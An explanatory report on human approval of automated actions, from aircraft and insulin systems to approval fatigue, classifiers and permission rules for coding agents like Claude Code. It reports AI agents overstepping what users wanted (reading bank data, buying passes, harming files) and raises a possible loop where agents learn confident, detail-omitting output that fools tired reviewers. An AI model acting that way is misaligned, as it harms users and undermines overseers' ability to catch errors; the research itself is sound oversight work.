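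The US Air Force began to use Auto GCAS on its F-16s in 2014 and has credited it with saving at least eight pilots. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system rolled his diving aircraft upright and pulled it up. Cases like this are strong because an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have died without the system. However, a count of lives saved leaves out unnecessary activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so the count alone isn't enough to apply the rule.

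Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year of service for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because of reports that it had saved lives, though many kept a healthy scepticism. They did not think that an activation damaged a pilot's reputation, which removes one reason to switch the system off. But the researchers also found that the display cue for an approaching activation could change how pilots flew. If pilots used the system to judge how low they could fly, it would lose part of its safety benefit.

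Pilots may accept Auto GCAS more easily than drivers accepted the blocked lane change because the system does something pilots want done but have failed to do. It also acts rarely and leaves them free to fly as they like until the last moment.

### From suggested doses to automatic insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day and night, and too much can be as dangerous as too little. Many insulin pumps have a calculator that suggests a dose, which the user confirms. A closed-loop system reads a glucose sensor and changes the insulin supply without waiting for confirmation. If it does so every five minutes, it can make 288 adjustments a day, far more than anyone could approve, especially overnight. Each adjustment is small, and the system can correct it after the next reading.

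Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested such a system on 112 people in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Another 56 people used a pump and a glucose sensor without the closed loop. The first group's glucose was in the target range 61 percent of the time before the trial and 71 percent during it, while the comparison group stayed at 59 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose, but one person using the closed loop developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin.

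In hospitals, closed-loop insulin delivery takes over dosing decisions from staff. Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery for Glycemic Control in Noncritical Care*, studied 136 patients with type 2 diabetes on general wards. Patients with the closed loop spent 65.8 percent of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 41.5 percent for those who received conventional insulin injections, and they did not have more episodes of low glucose.

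The Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022) went further in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*. Users entered their body weight and the rough size of each meal, but the device determined every dose. Over 13 weeks, their average glycated haemoglobin, a measure of glucose over the preceding months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent, while it stayed at 7.7 percent with standard care. Severe low glucose was more frequent with the device, at 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years compared with 10.8, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. It still deserves attention because approval is supposed to prevent rare harms.

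None of these trials compared the same algorithm with and without a person's confirmation, so they can't show whether the benefit comes from more frequent adjustments, better calculations or fewer human mistakes. They do show that patients can do better when a machine acts without asking about each dose.

The system that Brown and colleagues tested still left meal doses to the user. Each dose is large enough to do harm, and the user knows what she is about to eat before the sensor can detect it, so her answer adds information the system lacks. Asking about meals also takes only a few requests a day.

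## What happens when the requests keep coming?

People check requests less carefully as they answer more of them, a decline called approval fatigue, and they can miss one that is clearly dangerous. A coding agent may ask a programmer to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, far more than an insulin pump that asks only about meals. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, put one dangerous command among the requests that 1,053 paid testers were answering, and 86 percent of the testers approved it.

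### How approving becomes a habit

One cause of approval fatigue is habituation, or "decreased response to repeated stimulation". According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, the brain forms a mental model of a warning when a person first sees it. When another warning appears, the brain automatically compares it with the model, and if the two are similar, the person pays less attention. Each repetition makes the model more stable. Attention partly recovers after a break from the warnings, because the model fades.

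People can start to habituate to warnings almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

Habituation can also carry over to a warning that someone has never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings*, paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 routine notices about their score. The people who had dismissed the notices paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it, and the effect depended on how much the warning looked like the notices. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, which let the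 researchers rule out tiredness as the explanation. A programmer who has clicked through many harmless notices may therefore be habituated to the first dangerous request before it appears.

People may also stop reading requests for reasons that have little to do with how the requests look. They may have too many to read, or may have learned that the requests are nearly always harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving requests to keep work moving, which an observer could mistake for growing trust. A break might help someone who is tired, but it would do little for someone who has decided that the requests aren't worth reading.

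### From browser warnings to medication alerts

Researchers noticed the problem in web browsers long before coding agents existed. A security certificate helps show that a website is genuine, and browsers warn users when they can't verify it. Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues tested these warnings in a laboratory for *Crying Wolf* (2009). According to Computerwoche's *Security certificate warnings don't work, researchers say*, between 55 and 100 percent of participants ignored them, depending on the browser.

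People heeded warnings more often in everyday use than in laboratory experiments. *Alice in Warningland* analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's certificate warnings. Experiments can exaggerate how often people ignore warnings, because participants may feel safe in a laboratory or want to finish their assigned task.

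In a study of habituation, Vance and colleagues followed 102 students as they installed apps on their own phones over three weeks. The researchers told the students not to install any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and used a quiz to make sure they knew which four. The students rejected 87 percent of the risky apps at first and 64 percent by the end. The final rate was 55 percent among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76 percent among those whose warnings kept changing.

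These students knew exactly what to look for and saw fewer than five warnings a day, so scrutiny can decline even without frequent requests. But habituation may not explain the whole decline. The apps were actually safe, so students who installed a supposedly risky one suffered no harm and may have concluded that the rule didn't matter.

Medical software produces far more warnings. It alerts doctors to dangerous drug combinations and reminds them about tests and vaccinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts, often for good reasons. Its own data cover three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, who received more than 1.2 million reminders.

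Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. However, seeing more patients made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although one would expect a decline if clinicians simply grew numb to them.

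This suggests that overload and needless repetition did more harm in these clinics than habituation did. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Their own study compared clinicians who differed in many ways, so it can't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. But it gives designers a reason to remove duplicate requests before they try to make each one more noticeable.

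Asking approvers whether they feel fatigued may not identify those who have stopped reading requests. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said that poor alerts caused them little fatigue because they did not rely on the alerts.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's experiment measured whether people caught a dangerous request, which records of everyday approvals usually can't show. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a research vendor recruited the 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. As they worked, Claude Code asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded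 whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran if they did.

The testers caught the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic also gave the commands to an automated classifier, an AI system that decides whether to block an action, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The published figures imply the following results:

| 1,053 dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
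|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped each command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Human review added almost nothing because the testers rarely caught what the classifier missed.

The testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the previous section's invented example, an approver had to catch about 12 percent of errors before asking was worthwhile. With the same costs, it would have been worth asking these testers early in a session but not after 50 requests.

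Approval fatigue can explain that decline, but it can't easily explain why the testers missed about five commands in six even at the start. Some may have already been in the habit of approving requests, or may not have understood the commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Even a careful reader who wasn't tired could miss that danger, though the danger in Anthropic's commands was supposed to be obvious.

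The experiment is strong evidence that people can approve a clearly dangerous command while working through a series of routine ones, but weaker evidence of how often programmers do so in their own work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. A programmer protecting a company's live database would have more reason to check each command. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual, so the rate in the experiment could be higher or lower than in ordinary work.

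Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making automated review the default. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the company chose which comparison to run. Anthropic reported how many dangerous commands each side stopped but not how many safe ones, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some of the missing data for an earlier version. That classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions requested in its employees' sessions, so it was not refusing everything. It also missed 17 percent of real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, but there were only 52 of these, so the true miss rate could be quite different.

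Records of real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another model judged that 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Users weren't randomly assigned to a type of review, so the two groups may also have differed in the work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

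### Why an approval rate proves little

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe, but it thinks that such a high rate suggests that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show this. If 1 percent of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them and a careless one approves 100 percent. Both are above the 97 percent that Anthropic reports, and very different reviewers could arrive at 97 percent:

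| Invented example: 1,000 commands, 10 dangerous | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Careless reviewer | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Cautious reviewer | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Misguided reviewer | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |

In the previous section's notation, a reviewer rejects a share p·d + (1 − p)·f of all requests, where p is the chance that a request is wrong, d is the catch rate and f is the false rejection rate. The approval rate determines this sum but not p, d or f individually. To measure the catch rate, researchers need requests they know are wrong, either because they planted them, as Anthropic did, or because someone identified the errors later. Using errors identified later can overstate the catch rate, because errors that nobody notices are not counted.

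Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presents for approval before starting work. This suggests that programmers are willing to say no to the agent. A plan sets the direction of the work, so it is easier to have an opinion about than a single command. But people may reject a harmless plan because they want a different design or have changed their minds, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would catch a harmful step hidden in a plan.

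A rising approval rate is hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people declined over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

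Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned that the code was good would have kept inspecting it as closely. They may be right, but comments are a poor measure of inspection. Better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because even careful reviewers would find less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

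Researchers can ask people how closely they review requests, though the answers depend on honesty and memory. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61 percent, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. These developers may have expected to find any problem when they read the code, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

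Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve more freely may also see more go wrong, so the result doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will make people read each request.

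### Can more requests make a system less safe?

If each request leaves the approver less attentive to the next, asking has a drawback that the previous section's rule didn't account for. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous. A filter selects 40 for approval, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the approver catches six of those eight, or 75 percent. If the system asks about all 200 instead, she sees all 10 dangerous actions. But if the extra work reduces her catch rate to 40 percent, she stops only four. In this example, asking about everything is safer only if her catch rate stays above 60 percent.

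In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explores this trade-off with a computer model. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many deliberately difficult to judge, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The system asked a simulated reviewer about every action that scored above a threshold and allowed the rest, so lowering the threshold meant more requests.

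The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, called its capacity. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each request until it reached 20 percent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60 percent chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th request and a 20 percent chance at the 65th. Turan tried three capacities to find what share of actions the system should ask about to let the least danger through.

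| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking permission for every action was less safe than asking for roughly two-thirds of them. At first, extra requests helped the reviewer catch dangers that the system would have allowed. Past the safest point, additional requests revealed few new dangers and left the reviewer more tired when checking the others.

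These results come from a simulation, not from trials with people, and Turan says the pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that a fresh reviewer never misses anything. If the reviewer caught only half as many dangers at every stage, more danger would get through, but the safest share would stay the same. How quickly people tire matters more, and nobody has fitted Turan's curve to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also never rests, whereas the students installing apps partly recovered after a day or more without warnings.

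The percentages would not apply directly to ordinary work, where most actions are harmless. But the fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment was proportionally much larger than the fall that would make asking about everything backfire in the example with 200 actions. A designer who adds a request may therefore make the person less likely to catch a more important error later.

### Does overseeing an agent erode the skills it requires?

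Fatigue within a session should lessen with rest, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in ways that last longer. They say an approver needs to know the task, be aware of what the agent is doing, and be in the habit of questioning it. People keep these abilities by using them. When an agent does the work, the person has fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations or solve problems, and so becomes less able to judge the agent's proposals. A newcomer may never acquire the skills.

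The argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. As automation takes over routine work, the operator gets less practice but must still handle the rare cases it can't. Those are often the most difficult cases, and the lack of practice leaves her less prepared for them.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could extend to the agents. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions and may treat an approval as a sign of success. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals could produce agents that write more confidently and leave out awkward details. This would make errors harder to spot and further weaken people's judgement. The concern is reasonable, but the paper presents it as a possible feedback loop and doesn't show one operating in a deployed agent.

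The evidence for the loss of skill comes from tasks that vary in how closely they resemble approving an agent's actions. A 2025 study of whether exposure to AI assistance had weakened colonoscopy doctors' own skills is among the most relevant. These doctors are experienced professionals who look for rare abnormalities, much as an approver looks for rare errors. But the study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to its findings.

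Another study recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found weaker connectivity among those who used a language model. This study is less relevant here because the participants were writing, not supervising. Lower connectivity during a task also doesn't show that someone has lost an ability. Mitchell and colleagues also cite personal accounts, including one from a doctor who gave up AI note-taking software. Such accounts can identify a problem, but people who have had a bad experience may be more likely to write about it.

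None of this evidence shows whether people who approve agents' actions for months become worse at catching errors. In Anthropic's experiment, testers' catch rate fell within a single session, which is too short for much lasting loss of skill. The research supports the claim that relying on automation can weaken abilities that oversight needs. It is plausible, but not established, that overseeing automation also weakens them. The difference between lost attention and lost skill matters because a break can restore attention, but a lost skill is likely to return only with practice at doing the work unaided.

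Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The contrast with search engines is convincing. The claim that people can't keep up is less certain, because they might adapt by changing how they supervise even if they never get better at reading individual requests.

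Another objection is that clearer explanations and better records of what agents do will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a person needs attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. Their argument seems right for fatigue, since someone who has stopped reading requests won't benefit from longer ones. They also want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI.

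The final objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences can't be relied on to produce it if the people giving feedback prefer fluent and agreeable answers. Anthropic's classifier suggests a more limited objection, that software can take over part of the checking long before oversight becomes unnecessary. It stopped far more of the planted commands than people did, and it didn't tire. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for matters that don't require human judgement. Checking is harder when the danger depends on what the user meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from its earlier classifier, the software correctly identified an action as risky but misclassified it as one the user had agreed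 to.

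## Why do people give up the right to be asked?

People turn off approval requests because they trust the system, because they have stopped reading the requests, or because answering takes too much time. Usage records look much the same in each case. By June 2026, 62 percent of people using the coding agent Claude Code had at some point turned off its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

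These people were using standing permissions, rules that authorise a whole class of future actions. Such a rule can be narrow and sensible. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read her calendar but wants it to ask before sending an invitation. At the other extreme, a single setting can authorise everything an agent does.

### One decision, several causes

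The earlier rule for when asking is worthwhile can help separate the causes. A programmer deciding whether to keep the requests can apply it with her own estimates. Trust lowers her estimate of p, the chance that a proposal is wrong. Fatigue lowers d, her catch rate, and a deadline raises c, the burden of answering. The other values in the table are unchanged.

| Invented example: the programmer | Her estimate of p | Catch rate (d) | Cost of answering (c) | Loss that asking prevents, by her estimate | Total cost of asking |
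|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is careful and has time | 1% | 50% | 1 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Trusts the agent | 0.1% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Has stopped reading closely | 1% | 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Is in a hurry | 1% | 50% | 6 | 5 | 6.2 |

Only the first programmer has a reason to keep the requests. If the true error rate is still 1 percent, the trusting programmer gives up a check that prevented ten times as much harm as she thought. The programmer who has stopped reading the requests loses little protection, because she was catching almost no errors, but the agent may not be good enough to act alone. The programmer in a hurry may be making a sensible choice, or she may be saving her own time by putting her employer at risk.

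A programmer can also lower L, the loss from a wrong action, for example by letting the agent work on a copy of her files. She might then switch off the permission requests even if she does not trust the agent at all.

Researchers could tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. Someone who trusts the agent should want permission requests back after it makes a serious mistake. Someone who is tired of the requests should read them more closely after a break, and someone in a hurry should keep them if they become quicker to answer. Most of the evidence on coding agents instead comes from observing who switches the requests off and what else they do.

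### Monitoring the agent or ignoring it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approving any individual action in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. But experienced people also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the time from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

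Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is evidence for this, because someone who had stopped paying attention would be expected to interrupt less.

However, the two trends don't show that people monitor the sessions they approve automatically. Suppose experienced users approve everything automatically in 40 percent of their sessions and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15 percent of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is 9 percent. It would also be 9 percent if they interrupted 9 percent of turns in both kinds of session. Only the interruption rate within the automatically approved sessions could distinguish these cases.

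People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of the 500,000 interruptions Claude classified. Another 17 percent occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, people had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. People who interrupt for these reasons are following the work, but they might still overlook a dangerous command that appears to serve the right goal.

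The change in people's behaviour may also have causes other than experience. Claude Code asked about each action by default, so some new users may have wanted fewer requests from the start and taken time to find the setting for automatic approval. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February, a person had to average about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would probably have used it less, so the most experienced users would be a more trusting group.

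The best sign that trust is justified comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They relied on the agent more as it performed better, as people should if their trust is calibrated. But they worked for the company that makes the agent, and Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded.

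A separate analysis of agents built by Anthropic's customers suggests that practicality matters too. People had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. If supervision depended only on trust, one might expect more of it on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

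Monitoring can replace approval when a person can stop or undo a mistake, but nobody can recall an email the agent has already sent. In the same analysis, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible. Even at that rate, an agent that took 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones. A person may lose little by giving up approval for the rest, if the system can recognise the irreversible actions and still ask about them.

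Claude sometimes asks even when nothing requires it to. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. About 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A user who has turned off the formal requests therefore still gets some questions, but only when the agent recognises that it should ask.

### Broad rules and a new default

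By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent of the rules allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent let the agent run a programming language such as Python or Node. A rule that names only Python lets the agent do anything a Python program can do. Someone who writes such a rule may believe she has given up a small part of her control when she has given up nearly all of it, so the breadth of a rule is a poor measure of how much its author trusts the agent.

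The approval rate rose from the 93 percent that Anthropic reported in March to 97 percent in August. This is a reason to doubt that people used standing permissions to save their attention for the requests that matter. If they had allowed the harmless actions in advance, the remaining requests would have been riskier on average, and a careful person would probably have rejected more of them. But the agent may have improved in the meantime, and the people using it may have changed.

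After its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. In late October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its other Claude apps. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

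The new default gave some people more protection. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules as broad as the Python one, so the classifier checks commands that would otherwise have run without review. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. For those engineers, the realistic alternative was no review, so even a classifier that makes some mistakes was a clear improvement. The case for auto mode is weaker for someone who had been reading each request carefully.

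The change also makes later usage figures harder to interpret. Before August, most people who worked without approval requests had chosen to do so, whether out of trust, fatigue or convenience. Since then, new users may never have considered whether they want to be asked. People who already had a fixed default kept it, and anyone can still switch back. Switching back may now reveal more about users' preferences than staying with the default, because it requires them to act.

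### What developers want in exchange

Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers partly supports the idea that people monitor agents instead of approving each action. In the survey, 57 percent said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. They mostly intervened when the agent misunderstood the task (65 percent), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had requested (51 percent). Only 34 percent intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Like Claude Code's users, they seem to have watched mainly for work going in the wrong direction.

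Developers who give agents more autonomy don't seem to be replacing approval with other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in various development activities with the use of each safeguard and found no significant relationship in any of the 110 comparisons. In 48 of 77 comparisons, greater autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review. Careful review of the code didn't make up for this, since most of the developers who did it also tended to approve without close review. Only 20 percent of developers logged or audited what agents did, so most would have had little to consult if they later suspected a mistake.

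These results suggest that many people who give up approval simply check less. But it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk action without close review. The survey also did not ask about standing permissions, so some developers may have allowed safe actions in advance and answered requests only about the rest.

Personal habit also seems to matter more than the task. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for 2.1 percent. Developers who had calibrated their trust would probably give more autonomy where agents were reliable or mistakes did little harm. However, most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from developers adjusting autonomy in their own ways. It is harder to find a reassuring explanation for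 why the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other developers did.

There is some direct evidence that convenience is one reason. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding to handle were more likely to agree.

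Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and analysed 175 answers. Two-thirds mentioned reliability. But 59 percent asked for at least one of three other things: a way to see what agents do and why (35 percent), limits on what agents can touch (34 percent), or a way to undo mistakes (19 percent). One developer wanted it to be "difficult for the agent to create a large, silent failure".

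In the rule for when to ask, a more reliable agent has a lower p, while limits and an undo function reduce L. Seeing what the agent does helps a person interrupt it in time. Many developers would therefore accept being asked less often if they had other protection, even if they didn't believe the agent made fewer mistakes. Such protection is a better reason to give up approval than fatigue, and designers can provide it without persuading anyone to trust the agent more.

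Developers who defer to an agent, for example by no longer reading its requests, may not know why they do so. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what, to analyse a policy with an AI coding agent. At several points, a coin flip determined which of two defensible choices the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all when justifying their choices. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had persuaded the specialists or they had merely gone along with it.

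### Rules that people write in advance

Standing permissions might work better if people wrote them calmly, before any request interrupted them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were "overreach" that went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

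People in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the person. People in the third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Person approves each action | AI model reviews first | Person writes rules first |
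|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, after adjustment for differences in the actions and their order. They answered fewer requests, but the time they saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

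Participants left most decisions open, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The third group's assistants attempted 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules referred 199 to the participants, who approved 133. The assistants therefore carried out 148 overreaching actions, 133 of them with a participant's approval.

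People had understandable reasons to choose "ask". Three of the categories contained both necessary and unnecessary actions, so a person who never let the assistant spend money would also have stopped it from booking her ride to the airport. "Never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. But every action in the private information category was overreach, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for it. They couldn't know what requests would come, so they put off the decision. In 56 cases, participants whose rule was "ask" had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action. When asked, they approved 24 of those actions.

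This doesn't fully explain why the rules did worse than approval of each action, because the first group also decided about all seven overreaching actions as they arose. They approved 40 percent of them, while the rule-writers approved 67 percent of those that reached them. "Never" rules could account for part of the gap, since they had already blocked some actions that people would have refused. But even with automatic decisions included, 60 percent of the overreaching actions went ahead in the rule-writing group.

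Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the rule-writers answered fewer requests. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, so a request seemed part of a safe plan. Or the people who saw all 18 actions may have found it easier to notice which ones didn't belong. Yan didn't test either idea. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so the rule-writers didn't feel a loss of control that could have warned them.

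The experiment has other limits. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, although the gap was 25 points among the original participants alone. No real money or private information was at stake. Overreach also isn't always harmful. In the group that approved every action, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might welcome in real life.

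Yan's participants mostly kept the right to be asked, while many of Claude Code's users gave it up. The two groups had different backgrounds, but they also chose at different times. Yan's participants wrote their rules before the first request, for a day of 18 actions. A programmer can click "don't ask again" when a request is delaying her work and she expects dozens more. This suggests the inconvenience of answering plays a large part in the decision, though the programmer has also had more chance to learn what the agent does well.

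### Cars that stopped waiting for the driver

Drivers have a similar choice about lane changes. Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, which helps a driver follow a route on the highway, originally suggested a lane change and waited for the driver to confirm it with the turn stalk. In *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019), Tesla announced that drivers could turn this confirmation off. The car would then show a visual alert, with an optional chime or vibration, and change lanes unless the driver cancelled. This setting let drivers move from management by consent to management by exception. The car still had to detect the driver's hands on the wheel, and the driver remained responsible for the car.

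By then, drivers had completed more than nine million suggested lane changes, so they had plenty of experience on which to base their trust, though that total doesn't show how many suggestions were bad. Tesla said that the versions with and without confirmation were comparably safe when drivers used them properly, and that testers had driven more than half a million miles without confirmation. This is weak evidence, because serious crashes are too rare for half a million miles to rule out a moderate increase in risk, and proper use excludes the inattentive drivers whom confirmation might help most. According to Tesla's manual, *Navigate on Autopilot*, the car requires confirmation by default, so drivers who give it up have at least chosen to.

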